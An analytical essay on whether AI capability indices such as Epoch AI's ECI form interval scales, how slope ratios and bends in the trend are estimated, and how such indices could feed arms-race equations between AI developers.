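Epoch AI's own comparison of WeirdML and ARC-AGI violates independence because the order of difficulty reverses as the ECI rises. At an ECI of 140, the expected score is 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At 150, it is 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

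These percentages come from fitted curves, and any two logistic curves with different slopes cross exactly once. If the slopes are α₁ and α₂ and the difficulties are D₁ and D₂, they cross at a capability of

(α₁D₁ − α₂D₂)/(α₁ − α₂)

The crossing matters only if it lies within the capability range of existing models. Two benchmarks with slopes of 0.10 and 0.11 and difficulties of 130 and 160, respectively, would cross at 460, far above any existing model, so this pair would pass the test of independence in practice. WeirdML and ARC-AGI cross at their shared difficulty of 145.4, roughly the level of OpenAI's o3.

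Anyone repeating the test on actual scores would need several models at each level to show that a reversal wasn't due to chance. The two benchmarks' expected scores are 14 points apart at 140 and 13 points apart at 150, while a typical prediction from Ho and colleagues' fit is off by about 10 points.

Failing the test doesn't rule out an interval scale of capability. Narens and Luce also describe measurement structures that are not additive, and a formula with slopes could have intervals of its own. But the order of scores no longer justifies the ECI's intervals in the simple way that Luce and Tukey described, so those intervals depend on assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

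### Rasch's model and Mokken's

Psychometricians can tighten the assumptions or loosen them. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch tightened them by requiring every question's curve to have the same slope, so the curves never cross. A one-unit lead then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, just as a 100-point Elo lead means the same odds against every opponent.

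Few benchmarks would qualify. Epoch AI's Bayesian fit starts by assuming that slopes typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, then adjusts that figure to the data. If the starting figure is roughly right, only about one benchmark in six has a slope within 10% of the median, or six or seven out of 41. There are many more individual questions to choose from. The dataset that Krumdick and colleagues collected has 109,564, so even if only one in a hundred had a suitable slope, more than a thousand would remain. But questions selected because they fit the Rasch model can't be evidence for it, so the scale would need to be tested on new ones.

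METR's tasks come closest to meeting Rasch's requirement. If all AI models share one slope, METR's curve becomes a Rasch model in which the logarithm of human time is the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicts results better, which is encouraging. In a Rasch model, the estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so an additional success always raises it. METR's standard method gives each AI model its own slope, so an additional success can lower the estimate. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. Lewis attributes this to short tasks separating models less sharply than long ones. If so, a single slope for all tasks is also wrong.

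Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. Lewis calls it "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Suppose one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25, but we wouldn't conclude that the first person is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, loosened the assumptions. In the less strict version of Mokken scaling, a benchmark can have any curve as long as better models don't score lower. Far more data fit this version, but it can't establish that equal steps on the scale are equal gains. Suppose we cube every model's capability value and have every benchmark's curve take the cube root first. A step from 1 to 2 on the old scale becomes a step from 1 to 8 on the new one, but all the predicted scores stay the same, so no benchmark result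 can show which scale is right.

Under Mokken's assumptions, a modeller can determine who leads and by how many months, because a lag depends only on order, but can't measure acceleration. The ECI falls between Rasch's model and Mokken's, since it requires one shape of curve but allows different slopes. A modeller who needs rates of change could fit a Rasch scale to a set of benchmarks with similar slopes and check whether the same conclusions follow. If they don't, the original conclusions result from the choice of scale.

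### Michell's objection to psychometrics

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume ability is a quantity, with differences that one can add and compare, when they should check whether it is. A test can show that some people answer more questions correctly than others, but that doesn't prove that the ability behind the answers is a quantity. In his view, psychometricians build the assumption into their models and then present the output as a measurement. Lewis's case against the ECI is largely this objection applied to AI.

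Michell also raises the paradox that making questions more precise can remove information about the distances between models. With a slope of 1, a model that is one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model two units above it does so 88% of the time. With a slope of 10, both are right more than 99.99% of the time, so their answers no longer show how far apart they are. Ten perfectly sharp questions can only sort models into eleven groups. If the intervals vanish when questions become perfect, they may only have been a by-product of imperfect questions.

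One reply is that a sharper question does not measure ability better. A question with a strict threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it, so a question that models answer correctly with different probabilities gives more information. Lewis grants this but adds that the variation in answers must come from ability and not from unrelated noise. METR's data is a problem for this reply because 83% of the results are consistent. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks, and the intervals depend heavily on which tasks METR chose.

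Defenders of the Rasch model reply that it is a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement. Its parallel curves imply independence and double cancellation, so data can refute the model, and a scale that passes many tests of these conditions deserves some trust. This seems to me the best answer to Michell, but it doesn't apply to the ECI, because the ECI's curves cross.

Treating the steps as equal also has a practical defence, which is that researchers have long averaged IQ scores and used them in regressions, with sensible results. According to Lewis, this works because the methods tolerate moderately unequal steps and because the conclusions are often ordinal, for example that one group scores higher than another. The defence doesn't extend to a race equation, because its coefficients depend on the sizes of the steps.

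### How many abilities there are

Every scale discussed so far assumes that models differ in a single ability. If they differ in several, one model can be better at programming and another at reading images, so their order can reverse from one test to the next. This again violates independence, now for models instead of tests. It is a worse problem than unequal intervals, because even who leads depends on the test.

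Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models work out where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

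Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. The main component has positive weights on its leading benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The next one combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The models that fit this profile best were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 fit it least. Claudiness was only borderline significant when compared with components found in random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

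The figure of half the variation isn't directly comparable with the 86% that the scale of Ho and colleagues explains. Much of the 86% comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, and a principal component analysis first removes such differences.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In the world it calls "deep", one underlying ability governs all performance, so a developer that raises it improves at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming didn't produce models that are exceptional at math. The difference matters for a race model because, in the contingent world, a developer can respond to a rival by moving effort from one ability to another,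 and a single x might not change at all.

Other researchers disagree about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover the relevant abilities broadly enough. Krumdick and colleagues had far more data and found that several abilities predict results on unseen tasks better than one does. But their model also keeps one general ability that affects every question, so a general factor does seem to exist, though it doesn't fully explain the results.

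A version of the index from August 2026 rates both AI models and human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, on four axes: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores far better than a single axis does. The best AI models score above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts in fluid intelligence, so no single number could rank people and models correctly.

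The four axes are not very reliable, however. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. Even with assumptions about which human groups are better and about newer models usually improving on older ones, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Adding dimensions improves the fit, but each dimension needs its own scale with equal steps and has less data behind it.

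Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses a simpler method, which keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. A model can have a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. That 5-point difference is larger than the 4 points that separated the top three models in September 2026, so the choice of benchmarks can decide which model leads. The domain indices don't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

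### What thermometers suggest

Temperature measurement once had similar problems. Lewis draws on *Inventing Temperature*, by the historian of science Hasok Chang. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people want to measure. Liquids also don't expand evenly, so thermometers that agreed at the fixed points disagreed in between. In an extreme case, a water thermometer marked evenly between freezing and boiling would read about 28 at 50 °C, and its reading would fall as it warmed from 0 to 4 °C. *A benchmark is a sensor* similarly treats AI benchmarks as sensors with a limited range.

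Physicists found the right temperature scale by looking for laws that took a simple form on one scale and not on others. Equal weights of water at two temperatures, for example, should mix to a temperature halfway between them. Physicists later used thermodynamics to define temperature by the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, so the definition didn't depend on any particular liquid. Theory and instruments improved each other over many decades.

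AI capability could earn its units in the same way, and computing power is the most promising place to start. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is the return on it, and b is the quality of the training method. If equal steps in C are equal gains, tenfold increases in computing power should add similar amounts at different levels of the scale. Using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. A tenfold increase is then worth about 10, 11 and 7 ECI points, respectively. The lowest value belongs to the newest family, LLaMA 3.1. Perhaps its training method makes poorer use of computing power, or perhaps the scale compresses gains at that level. With four models per family, the data can't separate these explanations.

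A better test would treat computing power and training method as the two factors in conjoint measurement. Suppose that, among small models, a new method needs only a fifth of the computing power to match an old one. If better methods simply multiply computing power, the new method should also need only a fifth among large models. Checking this requires only pairs of models that perform equally well, not a link function. If the factor held constant across many methods and sizes, the logarithm of "effective" computing power would be an interval scale, and one could test whether the ECI is a linear function of it. Ho and colleagues considered that the benefit of a better method might depend on scale, but they had too few suitable models to find out.

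An interval scale requires only that a tenfold gain in effective computing power add the same amount of capability at every level. Lewis correctly warns that such a gain doesn't make a model ten times as capable, but an interval scale doesn't require it to.

Output is closer to what people care about than the time horizon is. METR's two studies of programmers suggested that output rises with roughly the fourth root of the time horizon. If five ECI points double the horizon, ten points should multiply output by about 1.4. To test this, researchers could repeat METR's experiment on a fixed research task, using one pair of models with ECI scores of 140 and 150 and another with scores of 160 and 170. If the stronger model gave a similar speed-up over the weaker one in both pairs, that would be evidence that equal ECI steps are equal gains for work of that kind. If the speed-up was a factor of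 3 in the upper pair and much smaller in the lower pair, equal steps would represent larger gains at the top of the scale.

Prices are a third kind of evidence, though Lewis points out that the price people will pay for an upgrade reveals its value, not how much capability it adds. Still, if buyers consistently paid the same percentage more for ten extra points, whatever the starting level, the index would at least have a stable relation to value. Prices also reflect speed, reliability and competition, so researchers would have to compare models that are similar in these respects.

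We would have the strongest reason to treat capability as a real quantity if computing power, output and price all had simple relations to the ECI, or to the same transformation of it. If each needed a different transformation, a modeller would do better to put output or computing power into the equations directly. The ECI's link to the time horizon is a start, because METR's timings of people don't depend on Epoch AI's fit. In a discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI said it was working on mapping the ECI to more interpretable metrics.

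Lewis sees measuring AI capability as easier than early thermometry in some ways and harder in others. Researchers can reset an AI model, test it repeatedly without tiring it, and disable parts of it. But mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one AI measure rises in a straight line and another exponentially. AI measurement also has no equivalent to the freezing point of water. The ECI's fixed points are two commercial products, which nobody can retest on new benchmarks once their makers withdraw them.

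Even without such laws, people can learn something about intervals by comparing gaps that differ greatly in size. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. By the same kind of judgment, capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. These comparisons rule out absurd scales, but they are too coarse to show whether GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4.

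## Estimating how fast capability is changing

A race equation specifies a rate of change, so a modeller needs to know how fast an index is rising and whether that rate is changing. The usual evidence for a change is a bend in the chart of index values against release dates. Analysts have found a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2024 and another in Anthropic's internal index in late 2025. Progress seems to have become about twice as fast at each bend.

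### Fitting two lines

To measure a bend in the trend, an analyst usually takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits one straight line to the scores before the bend and another to the scores after it. The analyst then divides the later slope by the earlier one, and a ratio of 1 means no change. If the date of the bend is unknown, a program tries every date and keeps the one at which the two lines fit best.

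In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used this method on their own scale. In the best fit, the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to about 16 ECI points a year.

The estimated slope of a capability index is much less certain than the index values themselves. If a developer releases five models at equal intervals over a year, and each index value has an independent error of 2 points, the estimated slope has a standard error of 2.5 points a year. If the developer releases them over three months instead, the standard error is 10 points a year, which is most of the pace the analyst is trying to measure.

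Searching for the best date also produces false alarms, because random errors almost always make the trend appear to bend somewhere. Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating benchmark scores. When the simulated pace of progress doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate noise level. When the pace never changed, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would only raise someone's confidence that one had occurred from 50% to 72%.

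On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study. In their simulations, benchmark difficulty rose steadily, so the error rates don't account for a sudden change in the kind of benchmark people use.

### Eight curves on four measures

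In April 2026, Epoch AI designed a harder test to find which of eight curves would have best predicted later results. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A program fits each curve to the data up to a cut-off, predicts the next six months, then moves the cut-off forward by one observation and repeats. A curve that bends only to follow past noise predicts poorly.

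Epoch AI ran it on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics tests, and an index made from WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases of three companies.

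A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change in slope. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a large scale.

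Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. For a race model, this uncertainty is serious. The exponential curve among the eight, y = A + Be^(ct), satisfies

dy/dt = c(y − A)

which is Richardson's runaway race between two identical sides, with c = k − a. On a straight line, k − a = 0. Data that can't separate the two curves can't show whether there is any feedback in the race.

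### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz traces how the estimated speed-up grew during 2026. Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. In November, METR added newer internal models and got 1.9.

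Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that AECI has grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the Anthropic-only index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

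METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of it. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment may not be decisive, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic has used a factor of two as a reference point. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in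 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Checking a promise to slow down would also require estimates of slopes. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. METR was examining the company's acceleration at the time.

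### A jump or a steeper line

A single large advance can look like a faster pace. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year, plus a one-off jump of 7 points soon after the supposed bend. In the first year after the bend it gains 22 points, so the slope ratio is about 1.5. Over two years it gains 37 points, or 18.5 a year, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The distortion shrinks as more data arrive, but METR had only about a year of data after the bend.

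Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of AECI with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The slope ratio came to 1.63, or 1.69 if the steeper line starts ten weeks later to give researchers time to use the model. So a jump could explain only part of the 1.9. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change, but thinks the internal models rule this out.

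Including internal models can overstate the rate of progress if they are dated differently from public ones. Suppose a company finishes its models two months before releasing them. If an analyst records public models by release date and the latest internal ones by completion date, 15 points of progress in 12 months looks like 15 points in 10 months, which is 1.2 times the true rate.

dprkay raises another doubt, which is that an index might tend to form straight lines whatever AI is doing. Benchmark makers respond to the models of the day, and developers respond to the benchmarks. If that keeps the index rising evenly, it could hide an acceleration as well as create one.

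### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a different picture. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A single score above the trend could be a one-off jump, the start of a steeper trend or an error, and we can only tell which from the scores of later models.

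Google's and Anthropic's indices can't be compared directly because each company chooses its own tests, but the public ECI allows a rough comparison. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the ECI, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If Anthropic had gained at that rate on the ECI while Google gained 15 points a year, Google would have fallen more than 9 points further behind between February and October. The public index therefore doesn't show one company improving twice as fast as the other, though a single strong model can close a gap for a while and Anthropic's best models may be unreleased.

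### What a slope ratio takes for granted

All these ratios assume that a point above the bend represents as much progress as a point below it. The table shows a hypothetical index that rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 130 and by 19 points a year afterwards. The last column rescales the index by counting every 1.9 points above 130 as one point.

| Years from the bend | Index | Same models, new units above 130 |
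|---|---|---|
| −2 | 110 | 110 |
| −1 | 120 | 120 |
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 149 | 140 |
| 2 | 168 | 150 |

The models keep their order, and every lag between them stays the same, but the speed-up has disappeared. In general, if a change of scale φ has one slope below the bend and another above it, then

new ratio = old ratio × (slope of φ above)/(slope of φ below)

Here the product is 1.9 × (1/1.9) = 1. The index's equal steps come from an assumed curve, so the benchmark scores alone don't rule out the last column. Anyone arguing that the acceleration is real has to explain why the unit didn't change at about the level where the bend appeared.

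### Lewis's explanation of the 2024 bend

Gregory Lewis suspects that the index's unit did change. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. These benchmarks may separate reasoning models more sharply than the older ones separated earlier models, in which case the same progress would produce a larger rise in the index.

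The ECI's equation gives each benchmark its own slope, which is supposed to correct for this. If a new test doubles every difference in log-odds, the fit should give it twice the slope and leave the capability values unchanged. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones on average. But the fit penalises extreme slopes, and when Lewis removed the penalty, the ratio grew to about two.

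Suppose the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but the penalty makes the fit treat them as only 1.5 times as steep. To match the same scores, the fit would have to overstate capability gains by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, so steady progress would show a slope ratio of 1.33. That distortion is substantial, but the ratio is still well below 1.95, so the rest of Lewis's explanation has to come from benchmarks that reward different abilities.

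Lewis extends the argument to METR's time horizon. METR's shortest tasks are single programming steps, while its longer ones require many. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Increasing p from 90% to 95% raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 12% to 36% on a 20-step task. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply. Models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time the horizon's growth sped up. The same distortion may therefore affect both the horizon and the ECI, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation.

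Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become sharper, and the fit may have corrected for this properly. It may also be that the old benchmarks only look less sharp because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them.

Epoch AI's other measures don't settle the matter. The mathematics index stays within one subject and estimates a slope for every question, so a shift between subjects is an unlikely cause of its acceleration. But its newer questions are also much harder and may need longer chains of reasoning. WeirdML's steady line is what Lewis would expect from an unchanged test, but it could also appear if developers had sped up only on the kinds of task they trained for.

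### Checking the level and the date

Comparing several developers' curves can help distinguish a fault in the scale from a real change in the rate of progress. This check is inferred from the logic of scales and is not a published test. Suppose the developers progress steadily, but the scale's units are smaller above a certain level. Each curve then bends when it reaches that level, so the bends occur at the same index value but on different dates, and the slope changes by the same ratio in each. A real cause that affects all developers at once, such as a new training method they adopt together, bends every curve on the same date, at whatever level each developer has reached.

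A real speedup also affects the lag differently from a fault in the scale. If a follower is 12 months behind and both sides speed up by a factor of 1.9 on the same day, the lag shrinks to 6.3 months, because the follower covers at the new pace the ground that the leader covered at the old one. If the apparent speedup comes from a fault in the scale, the lag stays at 12 months.

The check can rule out a fault in the scale more easily than it can confirm one, because every curve could also bend at the same level for a real reason. This would happen if AI starts to speed up research once it reaches a certain capability and each developer relies on its own models.

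Estimating how fast capability is changing also requires a separate curve for each developer. A chart of record scores can steepen even if no developer speeds up, because a faster-improving developer that starts behind sets the records once it takes the lead. Revenue shows the same effect, in units nobody disputes. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

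After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist separated ECI scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's showed no change in pace then, but a similar acceleration in late 2025.

The capability values that Ho and colleagues published allow a rough version of the check for 2024. The table gives each company's average pace between pairs of models, based on the models' release dates. One unit is about 24 ECI points.

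| Developer | Models up to mid-2024 | Units a year | Models from mid-2024 | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-4o (1.77) | 0.15 | GPT-4o (1.77) to GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.0 (1.40) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) | 0.43 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) to Claude Opus 4 (2.26) | 0.49 |

These figures are crude because they rest on only two models per period, and OpenAI's ratio of almost 5 is surely too high. But OpenAI's curve bent near 1.8 on the scale, while Anthropic's pace changed little between 1.8 and 2.3. If the scale's units had halved near 1.8, Anthropic's apparent pace should have doubled to about 0.87. The observed pace was 0.49, so Anthropic's real progress would have had to slow by more than 40% at the same point. The 2024 bend is therefore unlikely to be explained by a simple fault in the scale or by a cause that affected both companies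 on the same date.

The order of the models alone supports this. In July 2023, Claude 2.0 ranked below GPT-4, which was four months old. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked slightly above GPT-4o. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was only about level with o1, released five months earlier. Anthropic gained on OpenAI until mid-2024 and then lost ground. Stretching the scale cannot create or remove that reversal, because it leaves the order of the models unchanged.

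Lewis's explanation is still possible in a different form, because changing the mix of benchmarks can do more than stretch the index's scale. If the newer tests favour OpenAI's strengths, such as mathematics, they can raise OpenAI's models above Anthropic's at any level. Refitting the index with only benchmarks from before 2024 would remove this effect, but the strongest models have saturated many of those. A better test would keep the balance of subjects and task lengths constant from year to year and check whether OpenAI's curve still bends.

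The timing of the late-2025 bend raises doubts about METR's explanation. Every major developer had access to coding agents by then, so if they were the main cause, OpenAI's curve should have bent a second time and Google DeepMind's index should have bent too. nostalgebraist finds only one doubling each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that large-scale training in reasoning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and Anthropic may have used AI in its research more effectively than its rivals. But the public data fit a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up at least as well as they fit AI accelerating its own development. In a race model, the delayed speed-up would be a one-off change in Anthropic's constant push g, whereas self-acceleration would be a feedback term that grows with capability.

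## Putting an index into the race equations

To tell a delayed speed-up from self-acceleration, a modeller has to fit race equations to several developers' scores together and find out whether each developer's pace depends on its own level, its rivals' levels or neither.

### The procedure

There seems to be no published fit of this kind for AI developers, but all the parts exist.

1. Choose the actors, and the ability that matters to them.
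2. Treat each actor's capability as hidden, and each benchmark score as a noisy reading of it.
3. Write race equations for the hidden capabilities and estimate them together with the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.
4. Carry the uncertainty through to the final answer.
5. Repeat the analysis on other scales and keep the conclusions that survive.

Which actors a model includes can decide whether the race is stable. As Smith notes, three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose three companies each have a drag of 1.5 per year and react to each rival with a coefficient of 1. Any two of them would be stable, because 1.5 × 1.5 exceeds 1 × 1. But if all three compete at the same level x, each faces a push of 2x and a drag of only 1.5x, so x keeps growing.

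It is hard to treat a country as a single actor in this race. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but American companies keep overtaking one another. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In a two-country model, the US score is therefore the score of whichever American company is ahead, and an apparent reaction to China may be OpenAI reacting to Google.

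For the readings, a modeller can use Epoch AI's equation and noise term as they stand. But Epoch AI's fit treats two successive models from one company as unrelated. The race model connects them. A model released at time t has capability

C = x(t) + e

where x(t) is its developer's underlying level and e allows for a product that is better or worse than that level, for example because it is a smaller and cheaper version. The levels x and y of two rivals follow the race equations. Epoch AI runs its fit in PyMC, a program for Bayesian statistics, which could estimate the coefficients k, l, a, b, g and h in the same run as the difficulties and slopes.

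In a joint fit, a wrong law of motion can distort the capability values until they appear to confirm it, especially for developers with few scores. One safeguard is to compare the values with Epoch AI's own, which are fitted without a law of motion. Another is to predict the scores of models released over the next six months. The reaction terms are worth keeping only if they make these predictions better than setting k = l = 0, which assumes that no developer reacts to any other.

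A fit like this produces many draws, each with its own coefficients. A modeller can report the share of draws in which ab − kl is positive instead of a single best value. If that share is only 60%, stability is still an open question, even if the best estimate is positive.

### A catch-up race on two scales

The last step, changing the scale, is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the leader gains 15 ECI points a year whatever its rival does, and the follower gains 10 points a year plus half the gap:

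dC_L/dt = 15

dC_F/dt = 10 + 0.5(C_L − C_F)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap G changes at a rate of 5 − 0.5G. The gap settles at 10 points, which is eight months of the leader's progress.

A second modeller prefers a scale that doubles with every 5 ECI points, as time horizons roughly do, and so uses H = 2^(C/5). The leader's 15 points a year become three doublings, a growth rate of 3 ln 2, or 2.08 per year. The follower's own 10 points become 2 ln 2, or 1.39 per year. The second modeller keeps the form of the law and the catch-up coefficient of 0.5:

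dH_L/dt = (3 ln 2)H_L

dH_F/dt = (2 ln 2)H_F + 0.5(H_L − H_F)

Let r be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Then r changes at a rate of 0.5 − (ln 2 + 0.5)r and settles at 0.5/(ln 2 + 0.5), or 42%. On the index, this corresponds to a gap of 6.3 points, or five months. The table shows both races from a starting gap of 20 points.

| Years elapsed | Gap if the law holds for C, points | Gap if the law holds for H, points |
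|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Long run | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The two modellers have assumed different laws. When the first law is correctly converted to the new scale, its catch-up term becomes 0.5H_F ln(H_L/H_F). If the leader is four times as far along (H_L = 4H_F), this term is 0.69H_F, while the second modeller's is 1.5H_F, more than twice as large.

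In practice, the second modeller would fit the coefficient to data. If the real gap were steady at 10 points, the fit would lower the coefficient from 0.5 to (ln 2)/3, or 0.23, and both models would then describe the present equally well. Their forecasts for a policy can still differ. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level after 9.7 months in the first model and 10.2 in the second. In the first model, the follower then slows down and stops 20 points ahead, while in the second it keeps gaining more than 8 points a year. The change of scale therefore has little effect on the forecast of when a paused leader loses its lead, but it changes any forecast of how far ahead the follower eventually gets.

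A steady gap also makes it hard to tell whether the follower is reacting to the leader at all. If the gap stays at 10 points, a follower that gains 10 points a year plus half the gap will gain 15 a year, the same as one that ignores its rival and gains 15. Only a disturbance to the gap can distinguish the two. Claude Fable 5.2 created one in November 2026 when it raised the record from 169 to 174. If OpenAI and Google now improve faster than their earlier paths predicted, that is some evidence of a reaction, but not proof, because a new technique that reaches all three companies would have the same effect. Smith raises the same problem for two countries, which may both be responding to a third.

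### Writing the law in months

There is a way to write a race law that doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale. Let ℓ be the follower's lag, so that its level now, F(t), equals the leader's level at an earlier date, L(t − ℓ). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

dℓ/dt = 1 − F′(t)/L′(t − ℓ)

The fraction compares how fast the follower is passing a certain level with how fast the leader once passed it. A smooth change of scale multiplies both speeds by the same factor, because both belong to the same level, so the fraction stays the same. In the catch-up race, with time in years, the equation becomes

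dℓ/dt = 1/3 − ℓ/2

and the lag settles at two-thirds of a year. In words, the lag grows by four months a year and shrinks each year by half its length. A modeller who starts from this law needs only a scale that ranks models correctly. Rankings alone allow no law for two current levels, but this law also uses the leader's past as a ruler.

The lag is therefore the safest measure of a gap, and race models could use it more. But Richardson's first equation lets the leader speed up when the follower gets closer, and an equation for the lag can't express this because it has no variable for the leader's own pace. The lag also doesn't measure how much harm or advantage the gap brings, or how much work closing it would take.

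### Where the rivals stand

In November 2026, Stewart gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 166 in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released after the start of September, also had 169. So when Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic had been at about Astra's level for at most a little over two months, although a 5-point lead corresponds to over four months of progress at the usual pace. The lag is measured from when the leader was at the follower's level, so a sudden jump takes time to show up in it.

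For the United States and China, the table uses scores Epoch AI published on 1 September. The lag is the time since an American model first scored at least as high as the best Chinese model. The last two rows give Epoch AI's own estimates for open-weight and closed models.

| Follower and leader | Date | Gap, points | Lag, months |
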